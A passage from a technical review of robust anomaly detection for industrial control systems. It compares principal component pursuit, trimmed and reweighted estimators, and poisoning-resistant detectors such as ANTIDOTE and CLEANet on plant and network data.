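A cleaner subspace can make RAD less sensitive to some attacks. Suppose the training data contain outliers that push the two sensors in opposite directions, and a later attack does the same. An SVD distorted by the outliers keeps that direction, so a distance measured within its subspace changes during the attack, although the threshold may be too high to raise an alarm. PCP moves the outliers to S and drops the direction from L, so the attack has no effect on RAD's score. In SWaT, RAD ignores 33 of the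 51 dimensions.

Monitoring the residual as well would fix this, but would require storing one more threshold. The residual of a training row comes entirely from Sᵢ, the part that PCP treated as error, so the largest training residual would be the worst error in the record. A quantile of the training residuals would be a safer threshold than the maximum.

RAD uses the same threshold in every direction within the subspace, so the region it accepts as normal is a sphere. Maurya and colleagues point out that a sphere is too loose in directions where normal data vary little. On the Tennessee Eastman attacks, their ellipsoidal variant, EPASAD, raised average recall from 7.5% to 17.3% for micro-stealthy attacks, from 50.3% to 54.2% for stealthy ones and from 46.2% to 51.0% for direct-damage ones. On simulated data from the C-Town water network, recall rose from 54.8% to 64.3%, with 3.7% false alarms.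 RAD could use an ellipsoid too, but each radius would be another value that contaminated data could inflate.

The sphere is a particular problem if the sensors have different units. Dutta and colleagues do not mention rescaling the data. If they used raw values, a tank level that normally moves 150 mm either side of its centre would require a threshold of about 150 or more. A flow that drops from 2.5 m³/h to zero changes the score by at most 2.5, and a valve whose recorded state changes from 1 to 2 changes it by at most 1. RAD would then mostly detect unusual tank levels, which both SWaT attacks produced.

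RAD also scores each time step separately, which makes small, sustained shifts harder to detect. PASAD can detect a shift of half a standard deviation because it averages over hundreds of readings. The five plotted attacks all involve large changes, so they don't test this weakness.

### Long faults and rare events

The theorem of Candès and colleagues does not cover a fault that lasts for hours, because the bad cells are not at random positions. The cost ratio √(kf) still roughly indicates how PCP handles such a fault. A single sensor that is wrong for 10% of the record has a ratio of √0.1, or 0.32, so PCP should still move most of the error to S. Long faults in one sensor are therefore a smaller threat to RAD than the word "sparse" suggests.

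The risk is higher when a disturbance spreads to many sensors. The longest SWaT attack takes up about 8% of the attack file. If it disturbed 20 sensors by similar amounts, the ratio would be √(20 × 0.08), or 1.26, and the objective would be lower with the attack left in L. The subspace would then include the attack's direction, and the threshold would be at least as large as the attack's distance from the median, so RAD would miss a repeat of the attack. Similarly, in Candès and colleagues' airport video, PCP put the moving pedestrians in S but kept a person who stayed still throughout the clip in L, as part of the background.

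Conversely, PCP may treat rare but normal events as errors. Suppose a plant flushes a filter for 15 minutes a day, which changes ten sensors. The ratio is about 0.32, so PCP moves the flush to S, where it doesn't affect the threshold. Part of the next flush may still lie within the subspace and push the score over the threshold, causing a false alarm every day. Dutta and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so their plots don't show how often this happens.

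The burst experiment was an easy case by this measure. If each burst lasted one time step, two sensors were wrong in 4% of the rows, which gives a ratio of 0.28. But the bursts' regular spacing is close to the worst case for PASAD.

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010) show in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* that when whole rows are corrupted and the normal rows have rank r, no method can separate the two without further assumptions if the corrupted rows make up a share of 1/(r + 1) or more. With r = 2, a record might consist of three equal groups of rows, each along its own direction. Any two groups span a plane, so any of the three could be the outliers.

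For the ranks that RAD found, this limit is 5% in SWaT, 4% in Tennessee Eastman and 10% in the power testbed. The SWaT and Tennessee Eastman records contain 12% and 17% abnormal rows, both above the limit. RAD may still have worked on them, because many cells in real attack rows are normal and normal plant data don't fall into such awkward groups. But its success depends on features of the data that nobody has checked.

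For this case, Xu and colleagues propose Outlier Pursuit, which replaces PCP's l1 norm with the sum of the lengths of the rows of S, so that it discards whole time steps instead of single cells. They prove that it finds the correct subspace if the share of outliers γ satisfies γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121κr). With r = 18 and perfectly spread patterns, the guarantee holds only up to about 0.4% of rows, although the method may work at much higher shares. It would suit start-up periods better than PCP, but it would discard a whole row for one bad cell.

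### Noise and the shape of plant data

The exact-recovery theorem also requires L to have exactly low rank and S to be exactly sparse. Real sensors have small errors in every cell, a case Candès and colleagues left open. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) addressed it by requiring L + S to match M only to within a total error δ, the size of the noise.

They proved that the combined error in L and S then grows at most in proportion to the noise. The constant of proportionality is about 18n for an n by n table, so with 1,000 rows and columns the guarantee allows an error about 18,000 times the size of the noise. Their simulations gave accurate results, so the bound probably far overstates the real error.

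RAD uses the original version of PCP, in which L and S must add up exactly to the data, so neither theorem covers the experiment in which Dutta and colleagues added noise to every cell. All of that noise had to go into L or S. For a tall table of pure Gaussian noise with d columns, n rows and standard deviation σ, the penalty is about dσ√n if the noise goes into L (its nuclear norm) and about 0.8dσ√n if it goes into S. PCP would therefore put most of the noise in S and leave L fairly clean, which may explain why RAD still detected the attack even though S was no longer sparse.

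Plant records also have too few columns, relative to their rows, for the theorem to apply. For a rectangular table, the limit on the rank becomes ρᵣ d / (κ (log n)²), where d is the smaller dimension and n the larger. SWaT has 51 columns and 449,919 rows, so d/(log n)² is only 0.3. Even with κ = 1, the theorem would cover a rank of 18 only if ρᵣ were at least 60, and the proof needs ρᵣ to be small. For Tennessee Eastman and the power testbed, ρᵣ would have to be at least 42 and 26, respectively. PCP may still work well on the three records on which Dutta and colleagues tested RAD, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for any of them.

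## Trimmed, projected and reweighted estimators

RAD's robust PCA splits every reading into a pattern and an error. Older robust methods leave the readings unchanged and adjust how much each one counts. Trimming drops suspect rows. Projection searches for the directions along which the data vary most, using a measure of variation that extreme values hardly affect. Reweighting keeps every reading but gives suspect ones less weight.

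### Trimming: the minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator computes the mean and covariance from only the most tightly packed h rows, where the user sets h between half the rows and all of them. To find these rows, it picks the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, since the determinant grows with the volume the points fill. It then scales the covariance up by a constant, because the chosen rows are less spread out than the full data.

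Checking every subset would take far too long, so programs improve a rough guess by concentration steps, or C-steps. Suppose a level sensor reads 600, 610, 620, 630, 640, 900 and 900 mm, and h is 5. The program draws two readings at random, say 640 and 900, whose mean is 770. The five readings nearest to 770 are 620, 630, 640 and both 900s, with a mean of 738. The five nearest to 738 are the five good readings, with a mean of 620, and further steps change nothing. The subset's variance has dropped from about 17,500 to 200 mm².

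With several sensors, "nearest" means nearest in Mahalanobis distance, computed from the subset's own mean and covariance. The robust distance is the Mahalanobis distance computed from the final, scaled estimate. In this example, a reading of 900 is only 1.6 ordinary standard deviations from the ordinary mean of 700, but more than 11 robust standard deviations from the MCD's centre.

Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, review the method and its drawbacks. A C-step never raises the determinant, but it can settle on a poor subset. The standard program, FastMCD, therefore starts from many random subsets, takes two C-steps from each and continues with the ten best. They illustrate the method on 59 Italian wines with 13 measured constituents. Robust distances clearly flagged seven wines, while ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of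 them. A few outliers had also created an ordinary correlation of −0.37 between malic acid and proline, whereas the robust correlation was 0.10.

Raising h makes the MCD more precise but less robust. With h at half the rows, the breakdown point is close to 50%, but the MCD estimates the variances of two normally distributed variables with only 6% efficiency, so it needs about 17 times as many rows as the ordinary formula to be equally precise. For ten variables, the efficiency is 20.5%. With h at 75% of the rows, the efficiency rises to 26.2% for two variables and 45.9% for ten, but the MCD tolerates bad data in only a quarter of the rows.

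A second pass recovers much of the lost efficiency. It drops rows whose robust distance exceeds a cutoff that 2.5% of normal rows would exceed, then recomputes the mean and covariance from the rest. With h at half the rows, efficiency rises to 45.5% for two variables and 82% for ten. Low efficiency matters less for a plant with half a million training rows than for a laboratory with 59 wines, although readings taken a second apart are nearly identical and carry less information than the same number of independent readings. The 2.5% cutoff suits cleaning better than live detection, where it would cause about 2,160 false alarms a day at one reading per second.

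Choosing h well is still a research problem. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) addresses it, and *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) analyses how the largest distance inside the subset and the smallest distance outside it change with the share of retained rows.

Plant data cause three further difficulties, the first of which is the number of sensors. FastMCD starts from p + 1 random rows for data with p columns. With 50 columns, about one start in 215 contains no bad row if 10% of rows are bad, and about one in 88,000 if 20% are. C-steps can recover from a contaminated start, as they did in the example, but not reliably. Hubert and colleagues describe a deterministic version, DetMCD, which replaces the random starts with six fixed ones and runs faster.

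Scattered errors are also a problem for the MCD, because it accepts or rejects whole rows. Random errors in 1% of WADI's cells would leave fewer than half of its rows error-free.

Valves and pumps cause the most trouble for the MCD. If a valve is closed for 80% of the training record and h is 75%, the program can fill its subset with rows in which the valve is closed. The valve's variance in that subset is zero, so the determinant is zero too. The search stops there, whatever the other sensors' values, because no smaller determinant is possible. The robust distance is then undefined because its formula divides by that variance. With h at half the rows, nearly every two-state column has this effect. A regularised version, the MRCD, mixes a fixed matrix into the covariance so that the determinant cannot reach zero. It also works with more columns than rows, but it may still place every row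 with an open valve far from the centre. The MCD therefore suits levels, flows and pressures better than a full historian export.

### Projection: PCA-GRID and ROBPCA

Projection methods search for directions as PCA does, but replace the variance with a measure of spread that a minority of outliers cannot inflate. PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normally distributed data.

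Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the algorithm:

1. Subtract the geometric median from every row.
2. Start with the direction of the first sensor's axis. Combine it with each sensor's axis in turn, try a grid of angles between the two, and keep the angle with the largest scaled MAD.
3. Repeat the sweep over all sensors with a narrower range of angles each time.
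4. Remove the direction found from the data and search the remainder for the next one.

The single outlier that flipped the first principal component in the two-sensor example barely affects PCA-GRID. The scaled MAD along the second diagonal stays at about 0.14, compared with 1.4 along the first. Even if 250 of the 1,000 readings were at the outlier's position, the two values would be roughly 0.2 and 0.9, and PCA-GRID would still choose the correct diagonal.

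PCA-GRID has no closed-form solution, so its search takes time. With 51 sensors, eleven angles, ten sweeps and ten directions, it computes 56,100 MADs, each over every row of the record. On/off columns also cause problems. A valve that is closed more than half the time has a MAD of zero, so PCA-GRID measures no spread along that axis and may leave the valve's ordinary movements in the residual.

ROBPCA, from 2005, combines projection with trimming. It projects the rows onto many directions, uses robust centres and spreads to measure how far each row lies from the rest, and keeps the h least outlying rows. It then computes a principal subspace from those rows, projects the whole record onto it, and applies the MCD there, in perhaps ten dimensions instead of several hundred. According to Hubert and colleagues, the number of components has to stay rather low.

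### Reweighting: Huber, Cauchy and Tukey's biweight

Least squares penalises a residual t by t², so a reading ten times as far from the fit adds a hundred times as much to the loss. M-estimators replace t² with a function that grows more slowly. Huber's function is t²/2 for |t| up to b and b|t| − b²/2 beyond it. Tukey's biweight is 1 − (1 − t²/c²)³ for |t| up to c and 1 beyond it. The Cauchy function is (β²/2) log(1 + t²/β²), where β is a scale.

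Each function gives every reading a weight, so a program can fit the model by iteratively reweighted least squares. It fits the model, computes the residuals, converts them to weights, refits with those weights, and repeats until the fit stops changing noticeably. This table gives the weights for common settings, with distances in robust standard deviations.

| Distance from the fit | Least squares | Huber, b = 1.345 | Cauchy, β = 2.385 | Biweight, c = 4.685 |
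|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0 |

A reading's influence on the fit is its weight times its distance from the fitted value. Under Huber's function, the influence stops growing at a distance of 1.345, so a distant reading affects the fit as it would affect a median. Under the Cauchy function, the influence rises and then falls towards zero, and under the biweight it reaches zero, which meets the stricter standard that Wang and Romagnoli set for process monitoring.

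The mean of the seven tank readings is 700. With the median as the starting point and a scale based on the MAD, the Huber estimate converges to 636 and the biweight estimate to 620, which is the centre of the good readings. If the two bad readings were 9,999 instead of 900, the mean would be about 3,300, and the other two estimates would not change.

Because the biweight rejects large residuals completely, its total penalty can have several local minima, and a poor starting point may lead the program to fit the outliers and reject the good data. The program also needs a robust estimate of the residuals' scale before it can identify which ones are large.

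### Why discarding windows fails

A single bad reading appears in up to L windows of length L, as in PASAD's trajectory matrix. If bad readings fall at random and make up more than about 0.69/L of the record, more than half the windows contain at least one. For L = 500, that threshold is 0.14%, or about 28 readings in a record of 20,000.

Once more than half the windows contain a bad value, an MCD or ROBPCA fit has to include some of them, because it must keep at least half the windows, and its breakdown point offers no protection. Even when far fewer windows are contaminated, the method wastes data, because it rejects a window of 500 readings for one bad value. Centofanti and colleagues report that researchers have nonetheless applied ROBPCA to the trajectory matrix.

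A cellwise method such as MacroPCA, or a low-rank fit with a biweight penalty on each cell, can reject a bad value and keep the other 499 values in its window. But it weights each of the 500 copies of the same bad reading separately, so some copies may happen to fit the pattern and keep their weight.

### RODESSA: one weight for each reading

Centofanti and colleagues designed RODESSA (Robust Diagonalwise Estimation of SSA) around this fact. Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) applies the SVD to a trajectory matrix, as PASAD does. RODESSA replaces the SVD with a reweighted fit that gives all copies of a reading the same weight. It can also handle several sensors together by placing their trajectory matrices side by side.

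The fit proceeds as follows:

1. Compute three starting fits: the ordinary SVD, a fit that minimises absolute errors, and principal component pursuit, the method in RAD. Keep the one whose residuals have the smallest robust scale.
2. For each reading, average the squared residuals along its antidiagonal, and turn the average into a weight with the biweight function. A reading that is bad on its own gets a low weight.
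3. For each time step, average the capped results across the sensors, and apply the biweight again. A time step at which several sensors are slightly off together gets a low weight, even if no single one stands out.
4. Multiply the two weights, write the product into every copy of the reading, and refit the low-rank pattern by weighted least squares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops changing.

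The cap in step 3 prevents an extreme reading from one sensor from making the whole time step count as an outlier. Centofanti and colleagues prove that no round increases the total penalty, so the penalty converges, though not necessarily to its lowest possible value. They set the two cutoffs so that clean data would receive an average weight of 0.9.

In the short tank record from the PASAD example, discarding every window that contains the error code leaves one of the four windows. RODESSA can reject only the three cells that hold the code, which lie on the antidiagonal, and learn from the other nine.

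The simulations used the same four short series, all noisy cosine waves, on which the error of classical SVD kept growing. The outliers were either single values that were shifted or time steps that were shifted in all four series. Centofanti and colleagues repeated each setting 2,000 times and measured the error of the reconstructed series and of forecasts 20 steps ahead. They compared RODESSA with classical SSA and three robust versions of SSA, based respectively on absolute errors, principal component pursuit, and a biweight applied to each cell.

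Without outliers, RODESSA and the cellwise biweight were almost as accurate as classical SSA. The absolute-error method and principal component pursuit, the decomposition that RAD relies on, were noticeably less accurate. As the shifts grew, the errors of these two methods levelled off, while those of RODESSA and the cellwise biweight stayed small. RODESSA beat the cellwise biweight by the widest margin with 20% outliers and when whole time steps were bad.

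The test favoured the methods because each was given the true number of patterns, two, and the outliers fell at random. A jammed transmitter instead produces a long run of errors, which a low-rank fit might learn as a pattern. The series were also far shorter than a plant's. A record of 20,000 readings with L = 500 gives a matrix of 9.75 million cells, and each round would require solving about 20,000 small regressions.

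The real example uses 176 temperature readings from each coach of a six-coach passenger train, taken about every four minutes over 12 hours in summer. RODESSA flagged time steps at which all six coaches were too warm, most severely between 17:00 and 18:00. Railway experts attributed the warmth to the train standing at terminal stations with its doors open. RODESSA also flagged a time step shortly after 16:00 at which all six coaches were rather cool, though no coach's reading was low enough to stand out alone. It had the smallest errors overall in forecasts 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead.

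Centofanti and colleagues treat the temperature readings taken while the doors were open as unrepresentative, although the thermometers were accurate. This makes sense for describing the air conditioning, but a detector trained on the cleaned pattern would probably raise an alarm at every terminus. Whoever trains the detector has to decide whether a flagged event belongs to normal operation.

The RODESSA paper does not turn the method into an alarm. Its weights could help with PASAD's weakest part, the threshold, because they identify which readings to replace before the largest normal score is computed. None of the published tests covered here shows how well this works.

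### ANTIDOTE: a poisoned traffic detector

The most thorough test of these ideas in a monitoring system comes from computer networks. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a PCA detector that watches the traffic on a network's links and raises an alarm when the residual is too large. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra traffic, called chaff, along it while the detector is learning. The chaff turns the principal subspace towards that route, much as the outlier did in the two-sensor example, so the later flood leaves little residual.

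Their defence, ANTIDOTE, uses PCA-GRID to find the subspace and sets the threshold in a new way. The usual threshold, the Q-statistic, assumes normally distributed residuals. Nelson found that it worked tolerably with ordinary PCA but was far too low with PCA-GRID, whose residuals have a heavy tail. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, to the squared residuals. It estimates the centre from their median and the spread from their MAD, so a single very large residual barely affects the threshold.

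The data were traffic measurements taken every five minutes for about six months in 2004 on Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes and 144 traffic routes. Nelson trained the detectors on one week, poisoned one route at a time, and then simulated a flood on every route in each of the next week's 2,016 intervals.

Ordinary PCA missed 3.67% of the floods after training on unpoisoned data. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, PCA missed 28% if the attacker could see one link and 38% if the attacker could see the entire network. At any level of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods. Without chaff, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA, but it was better from 5% chaff upwards. At 20% chaff, PCA was close to guessing.

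Nelson compared the detectors across all possible thresholds, so that advantage comes from the subspace and not from the Laplace rule. Even on clean data, extra traffic on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles barely changed ordinary PCA's residual. PCA-GRID did not have this weakness on those routes.

Nelson also simulated an attacker who adds slightly more chaff each week while the detector retrains on the previous week's data, excluding whatever it flagged. The real traffic changed too much from week to week for PCA to work reliably, so this test used artificial traffic with stable statistics. With chaff growing 5% a week, PCA missed half the floods after three weeks. With 2% growth, PCA missed more than half after ten weeks, while ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20%. When the chaff grew faster, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose and then fell, because it flagged more and more of the chaff and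 excluded it from the next week's training.

A slow sensor drift in a plant that regularly retrains its detector would look much like this attack. But the simulated floods were all large and the same size, so the experiment does not show how a robust subspace affects detection of small manipulations.

### A guarantee for smart meters

Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, focus on the alarm threshold of a detector that monitors 200 household electricity meters in one neighbourhood. Each day, the detector divides the sum of the hourly harmonic means of consumption by the sum of the hourly arithmetic means, a ratio that falls when some meters report too little. It adds up recent departures from the ratio's usual band and raises an alarm when the total leaves a learned range. They set the range's upper and lower limits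 by fitting a constant to the training totals with a least-squares, absolute-error, Huber or Cauchy loss.

They trained on data from 2014 and 2015, tuned the settings on the first three months of 2016 and tested on the rest of that year. To contaminate the training data, they made 20% to 70% of the meters under-report by 50 to 300 watts on average from April to June 2014. This widened both the upper and lower limits. They then measured how much money an attacker could take while staying just inside the limits. For instance, under-reporting by 100 watts on 120 meters costs the utility about $35 a day.

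The Cauchy function kept this loss lowest, or tied for lowest, at the poisoning strengths tested. Its drawback was more frequent false alarms when there was no poisoning. In a version that penalises errors above and below the limit differently to reduce false alarms, the Cauchy threshold gave one every 45 days. Huber's function and least squares each gave one every 364 days, the figure assigned to a detector with a single false alarm in the test. Since poisoning is rare, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee recommend Huber's function, even though they consider the Cauchy function more robust.

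A likely reason is that a normal year contains a few unusual days. A function that discounts extreme values also discounts those days, so the limit ends up too tight. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, had already warned that some robust methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when the training data are clean.

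The 2025 paper offers a proof that the Cauchy function gives better protection than the Huber function. It treats the slopes of the two functions as their influence functions and shows that, for the same β, the Cauchy slope at an error s, β²s/(β² + s²), is never larger than the Huber slope, which equals s for errors up to β and β for larger errors. The inequality is correct. It also holds at the tuned values of β, 0.0002 for Cauchy and 0.0001 for Huber, although the two slopes are equal at an error of 0.0002.

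But the slope alone doesn't determine how far the threshold shifts. The shift also depends on how strongly the rest of the data hold the threshold in place, so the slope has to be divided by the average curvature of the function. For example, halving any penalty function halves its slope everywhere but doesn't change the fitted threshold. A smaller slope alone therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller shift or a limit on the attacker's gain, so the experiments support the ranking better than the proof does.

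### When normal operation has several modes

All of these methods assume that the good data form one group and that the bad data are a minority outside it. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* explicitly assumes that most observations come from a distribution with a single peak. Many plants violate this assumption every day as pumps alternate, demand drops at night, and filters go from service to backwash.

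Suppose a tank's level is near 550 mm for 70% of the time and near 750 mm for the other 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 mm around each. The ordinary mean is 610 mm and the standard deviation about 92 mm, so a detector based on them accepts both modes and everything between them. An MCD fit with h at half the rows uses only rows from the larger group, giving a mean of about 550 mm and a standard deviation of about 10 mm. Readings in the higher mode then lie about 20 standard deviations from the mean, and the detector would raise an alarm for 30% of normal operation. The second pass would not help, because it drops the same rows.

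ANTIDOTE had a mild form of this problem. The crudest chaff, which added a constant amount of traffic about half the time, worked as well against PCA-GRID as against ordinary PCA. The most sophisticated chaff, which the attacker tailored to PCA, had little effect on PCA-GRID. Nelson attributes the difference to the way constant chaff splits the data into two groups, which no subspace method can easily reconcile.

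*Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) extends the regularised MCD to normal data that do not form an ellipse. A simpler option for a plant is to fit one model per mode, using the recorded pump and valve states to sort the rows. This also removes the constant actuator columns that make the MCD collapse. But each model then has fewer rows, and a fault that fills 5% of the whole record could make up most of the rows in a rare mode, in which case no robust estimator can tell it from normal operation.

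## Cleaning the training data, and training neural detectors on data that stay dirty

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. This layer has too few units to copy every reading, so the network has to use the relations between sensors, much as PCA does. After training on normal data, it should reproduce normal rows well and abnormal rows badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. If the training data contain faults, the network may learn to reproduce them too. Engineers can try to remove the bad rows before training, or change the training so that they count for less.

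### How an autoencoder absorbs outliers

Training usually minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², summed over the rows, where x̂ is the network's output for the row x. The gradient of this loss with respect to the output is 2(x̂ − x), so a row influences the weights in proportion to its error. A row with an error of 60 has 60 times as much influence as a row with an error of 1.

An autoencoder with linear layers and this loss learns the same subspace as PCA. The outlier that flipped the first principal component in the two-sensor example would therefore do the same to a linear autoencoder with one unit in its narrow layer. A nonlinear autoencoder with enough units in its other layers can fit both the normal data and the outlier by learning a curve that follows the normal diagonal and then bends out to the outlier. Normal readings still get low scores, but so do later anomalies near the bend.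 A network with more capacity can fit more such bends, which researchers call memorising.

Stopping training early can protect a network against mild outliers, because networks usually learn common patterns before rare ones, but it does not protect against extreme outliers. In a linear network trained from small weights with plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its variance. Errors of size M in a fraction f of the rows have a variance of about fM². The normal pattern in the two-sensor example has a variance of 1.98. Errors of size 3 in 0.1% of the rows have a variance of 0.009, so the network needs about 220 times as long to learn them. The reading 60 units out, which is also 0.1% of the rows, has a variance of 3.6, so the network learns it before the normal pattern. An engineer therefore has to clip extreme readings before training.

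### Filtering first, then fitting

The oldest remedy is to remove suspect rows with one method and fit the detector with another. *Intrusion Detection Method of Industrial Control System Based on RIPCA-OCSVM* (2019) first uses a robust, incremental form of PCA to remove outliers and reduce the number of dimensions. Because the method updates the components with each new batch of rows, it doesn't need to hold the whole historian record in memory. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) then draws a boundary around the remaining rows. The SVM can also leave some training rows outside the boundary, up to a share set by its parameter ν. If ν is smaller than the share of bad rows, some of them end up inside, and if it is larger, normal rows end up outside. The abstract reports accurate detection in simulations, fast enough for real-time use.

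Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, filter the training data after compressing it and before fitting the final model. They train an autoencoder with an extra penalty on the distance between each row's compressed form and a central point, which packs the normal data tightly together. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then keeps any compressed row with enough neighbours within a set radius, along with those neighbours, and discards the rest as noise. They fit a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) to the remaining rows and classify rows with low probability as anomalies.

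They tested the method on traffic from a gas pipeline's control system and on a dataset of attacks on networked devices, with results for 5% and 10%, apparently the share of abnormal rows in the training data. They report that it beat seven other detectors, including a plain autoencoder and a mixture model without the filter. Both datasets record network traffic, so the test provides little evidence about jammed sensors. Another weakness is that the autoencoder trains on the bad rows before DBSCAN removes them, and its extra penalty pulls those rows towards the centre along with the normal ones.

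### A filter that always deletes a tenth

Aboah Boateng and Bruce (2023), in *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System*, filter the historian data themselves with a method called ECOD. For each sensor reading in a row of data, ECOD finds the share of that sensor's training readings that are at least as high and the share that are at least as low. It then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares over all the sensors, with one total for the "at least as high" shares and another for the "at least as low" shares. A third total uses only the share for the longer tail of each sensor's distribution. The row's score is the largest of the three totals.

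ECOD uses only ranks, so an error code of 9,999 mm counts no more than the highest ordinary level would. In a record of 10,000 rows, it adds at most 9.2 to a row's total score. With 50 independent sensors, normal rows have total scores that average about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a row with one error code hardly stands out.

ECOD also ignores the relations between sensors. Suppose the tank's level and floor pressure are each evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The physically impossible reading (0.8, 0.2) scores 1.8, while a reading of (0.95, 0.95) from a nearly full tank scores 6.0. A filter that removes the highest-scoring readings would delete the one from the nearly full tank first.

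The second phase trains two more detectors on the remaining rows, one for on/off signals and one for continuous signals. Both use copulas, functions that describe the dependence between variables separately from the distribution of each variable. The system raises an alarm when at least 80% of the time steps in a 30-second window look abnormal.

Aboah Boateng and Bruce describe the method as parameter-free, but it seems to remove a preset share of rows. The filter removed exactly 10% of the training rows from SWaT (49,680 of 496,800), and 10.0% of the rows from WADI and from a traffic-light controller. They used the PyOD library, whose detectors label the top 10% of rows as outliers by default. In SWaT, 10% is 13.8 hours of data. The tanks took about six hours to fill, so more than half of the deleted rows came from later, supposedly normal operation.

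They report an F1 of 0.93 on SWaT and 0.92 on WADI, and suggest that the filter may explain the results. There are two problems with this:

- They give no results for the second phase without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.
- Some of the figures do not fit together. A precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.86 on WADI give an F1 of 0.84. On one traffic-light test, F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which can happen only if the figures average over the normal and abnormal classes. If the SWaT figures do the same, a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 0.82.

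### Dictionary learning for plants with several modes

ECOD assumes that each sensor's readings have a single peak, and Aboah Boateng and Bruce leave data with several peaks to future work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Multimode process monitoring based on robust dictionary learning*, start from plants that switch between unlabelled modes. Dictionary learning represents each row as a combination of a few entries, called atoms, from a learned list. Rows from the same mode tend to use the same atoms. The method has four steps:

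1. Model the training table as X = DW + O + noise, where D holds the atoms, W holds the few atoms and weights that each row uses, and O holds outliers in a few cells.
2. Update W, O and D in turn, each time holding the other two fixed, until the fit settles.
3. Group the rows by the atoms they use. Each group gives one mode and its own smaller dictionary.
4. Reconstruct each new row with every mode's dictionary, and take the smallest error as the anomaly score.

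The model has the same form as principal component pursuit, the method in RAD, but replaces the single low-rank pattern with several small ones. The user does not need to know the contamination rate, but must set a limit on the number of bad cells per row.

In their simulation, five sensors depended on two hidden variables, and the system had two modes. They trained each detector on 2,000 rows from each mode, then repeated the training with 200 faulty rows added. The test data had 200 normal rows, followed by 600 rows with constant errors on two sensors.

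| Detector | Detected, clean training | False alarms | Detected, contaminated training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PCA, residual | 100% | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| Mixture of PCA models, residual | 100% | 6% | 69.5% | 5% |
| Earlier dictionary method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust dictionary learning | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.5% |

The amount of contamination probably made the test harder for the other methods. The 200 faulty rows were 4.8% of the data, and every detector set its threshold at a 95% confidence level, which can withstand at most 5% bad scores.

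Yang and colleagues also simulated a stirred tank heater with two modes, took 1,000 training rows from each, and added 200 faulty points to the level and temperature readings. The three methods they compared with their own failed to detect a later fault in the flow reading. Yang and colleagues report satisfactory results on data from an aluminium electrolysis process, and theirs is the only one of the four pipelines tested on process data from a working plant.

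### CLEANet: giving suspect windows less weight

Filtering means deciding whether to keep each row before the detector is trained. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps all the data and gives suspect windows less weight during training. Its network has only about 6,000 parameters. One encoder processes the data along time and another across sensors, and a single-layer decoder combines their outputs to reconstruct a window of 100 readings.

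CLEANet gives each window a contamination score c, based on how closely its compressed form resembles its nearest neighbours. The weight of the window's squared error is then

w = 1 / (1 + exp(α(c − τ)))

where τ is a threshold and α sets how sharply the weight falls. With α = 10 and τ = 0.5, a window with c = 0.2 has a weight of 0.95, and one with c = 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. The user has to choose τ but does not need to know the contamination rate.

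The published formula for c is the average similarity to the neighbours, which is high for typical windows. As printed, the formula would give the most typical windows the lowest weights. The surrounding text describes the opposite, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

A second part of the training uses contrastive learning. It groups windows into clusters in the compressed space, pulls windows in the same cluster together and pushes them away from the farthest cluster. SimCLR, the usual version of contrastive learning, treats all other windows as dissimilar, even those that overlap and share most of their readings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their clustering with SimCLR, F1 on SWaT fell from 0.80 to 0.54.

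They added the two parts one at a time. The F1 scores below are for SWaT and for PSM, a dataset of readings from eBay's servers.

| Training | SWaT | PSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 0.770 | 0.596 |
| With weights | 0.789 | 0.642 |
| With weights and contrastive learning | 0.801 | 0.673 |

Adding both parts to three existing neural detectors raised their F1 by 0.01 to 0.02 on SWaT and by 0.02 to 0.06 on PSM.

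These gains are only indirect evidence of resistance to contamination, because Zhang and colleagues did not inject any. They chose PSM as the most contaminated dataset after finding stretches of its training data that resemble labelled anomalies in its test data. SWaT's training data include the plant's start-up period but no attacks. The larger gain on PSM fits their explanation, but a test with known amounts of contamination would be stronger evidence.

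Zhang and colleagues also argue that large networks overfit contaminated data, but their sensitivity test gives this little support. On SWaT, changing the hidden layer size and the number of encoder layers made only a marginal difference.

### Removing rows by their early training history

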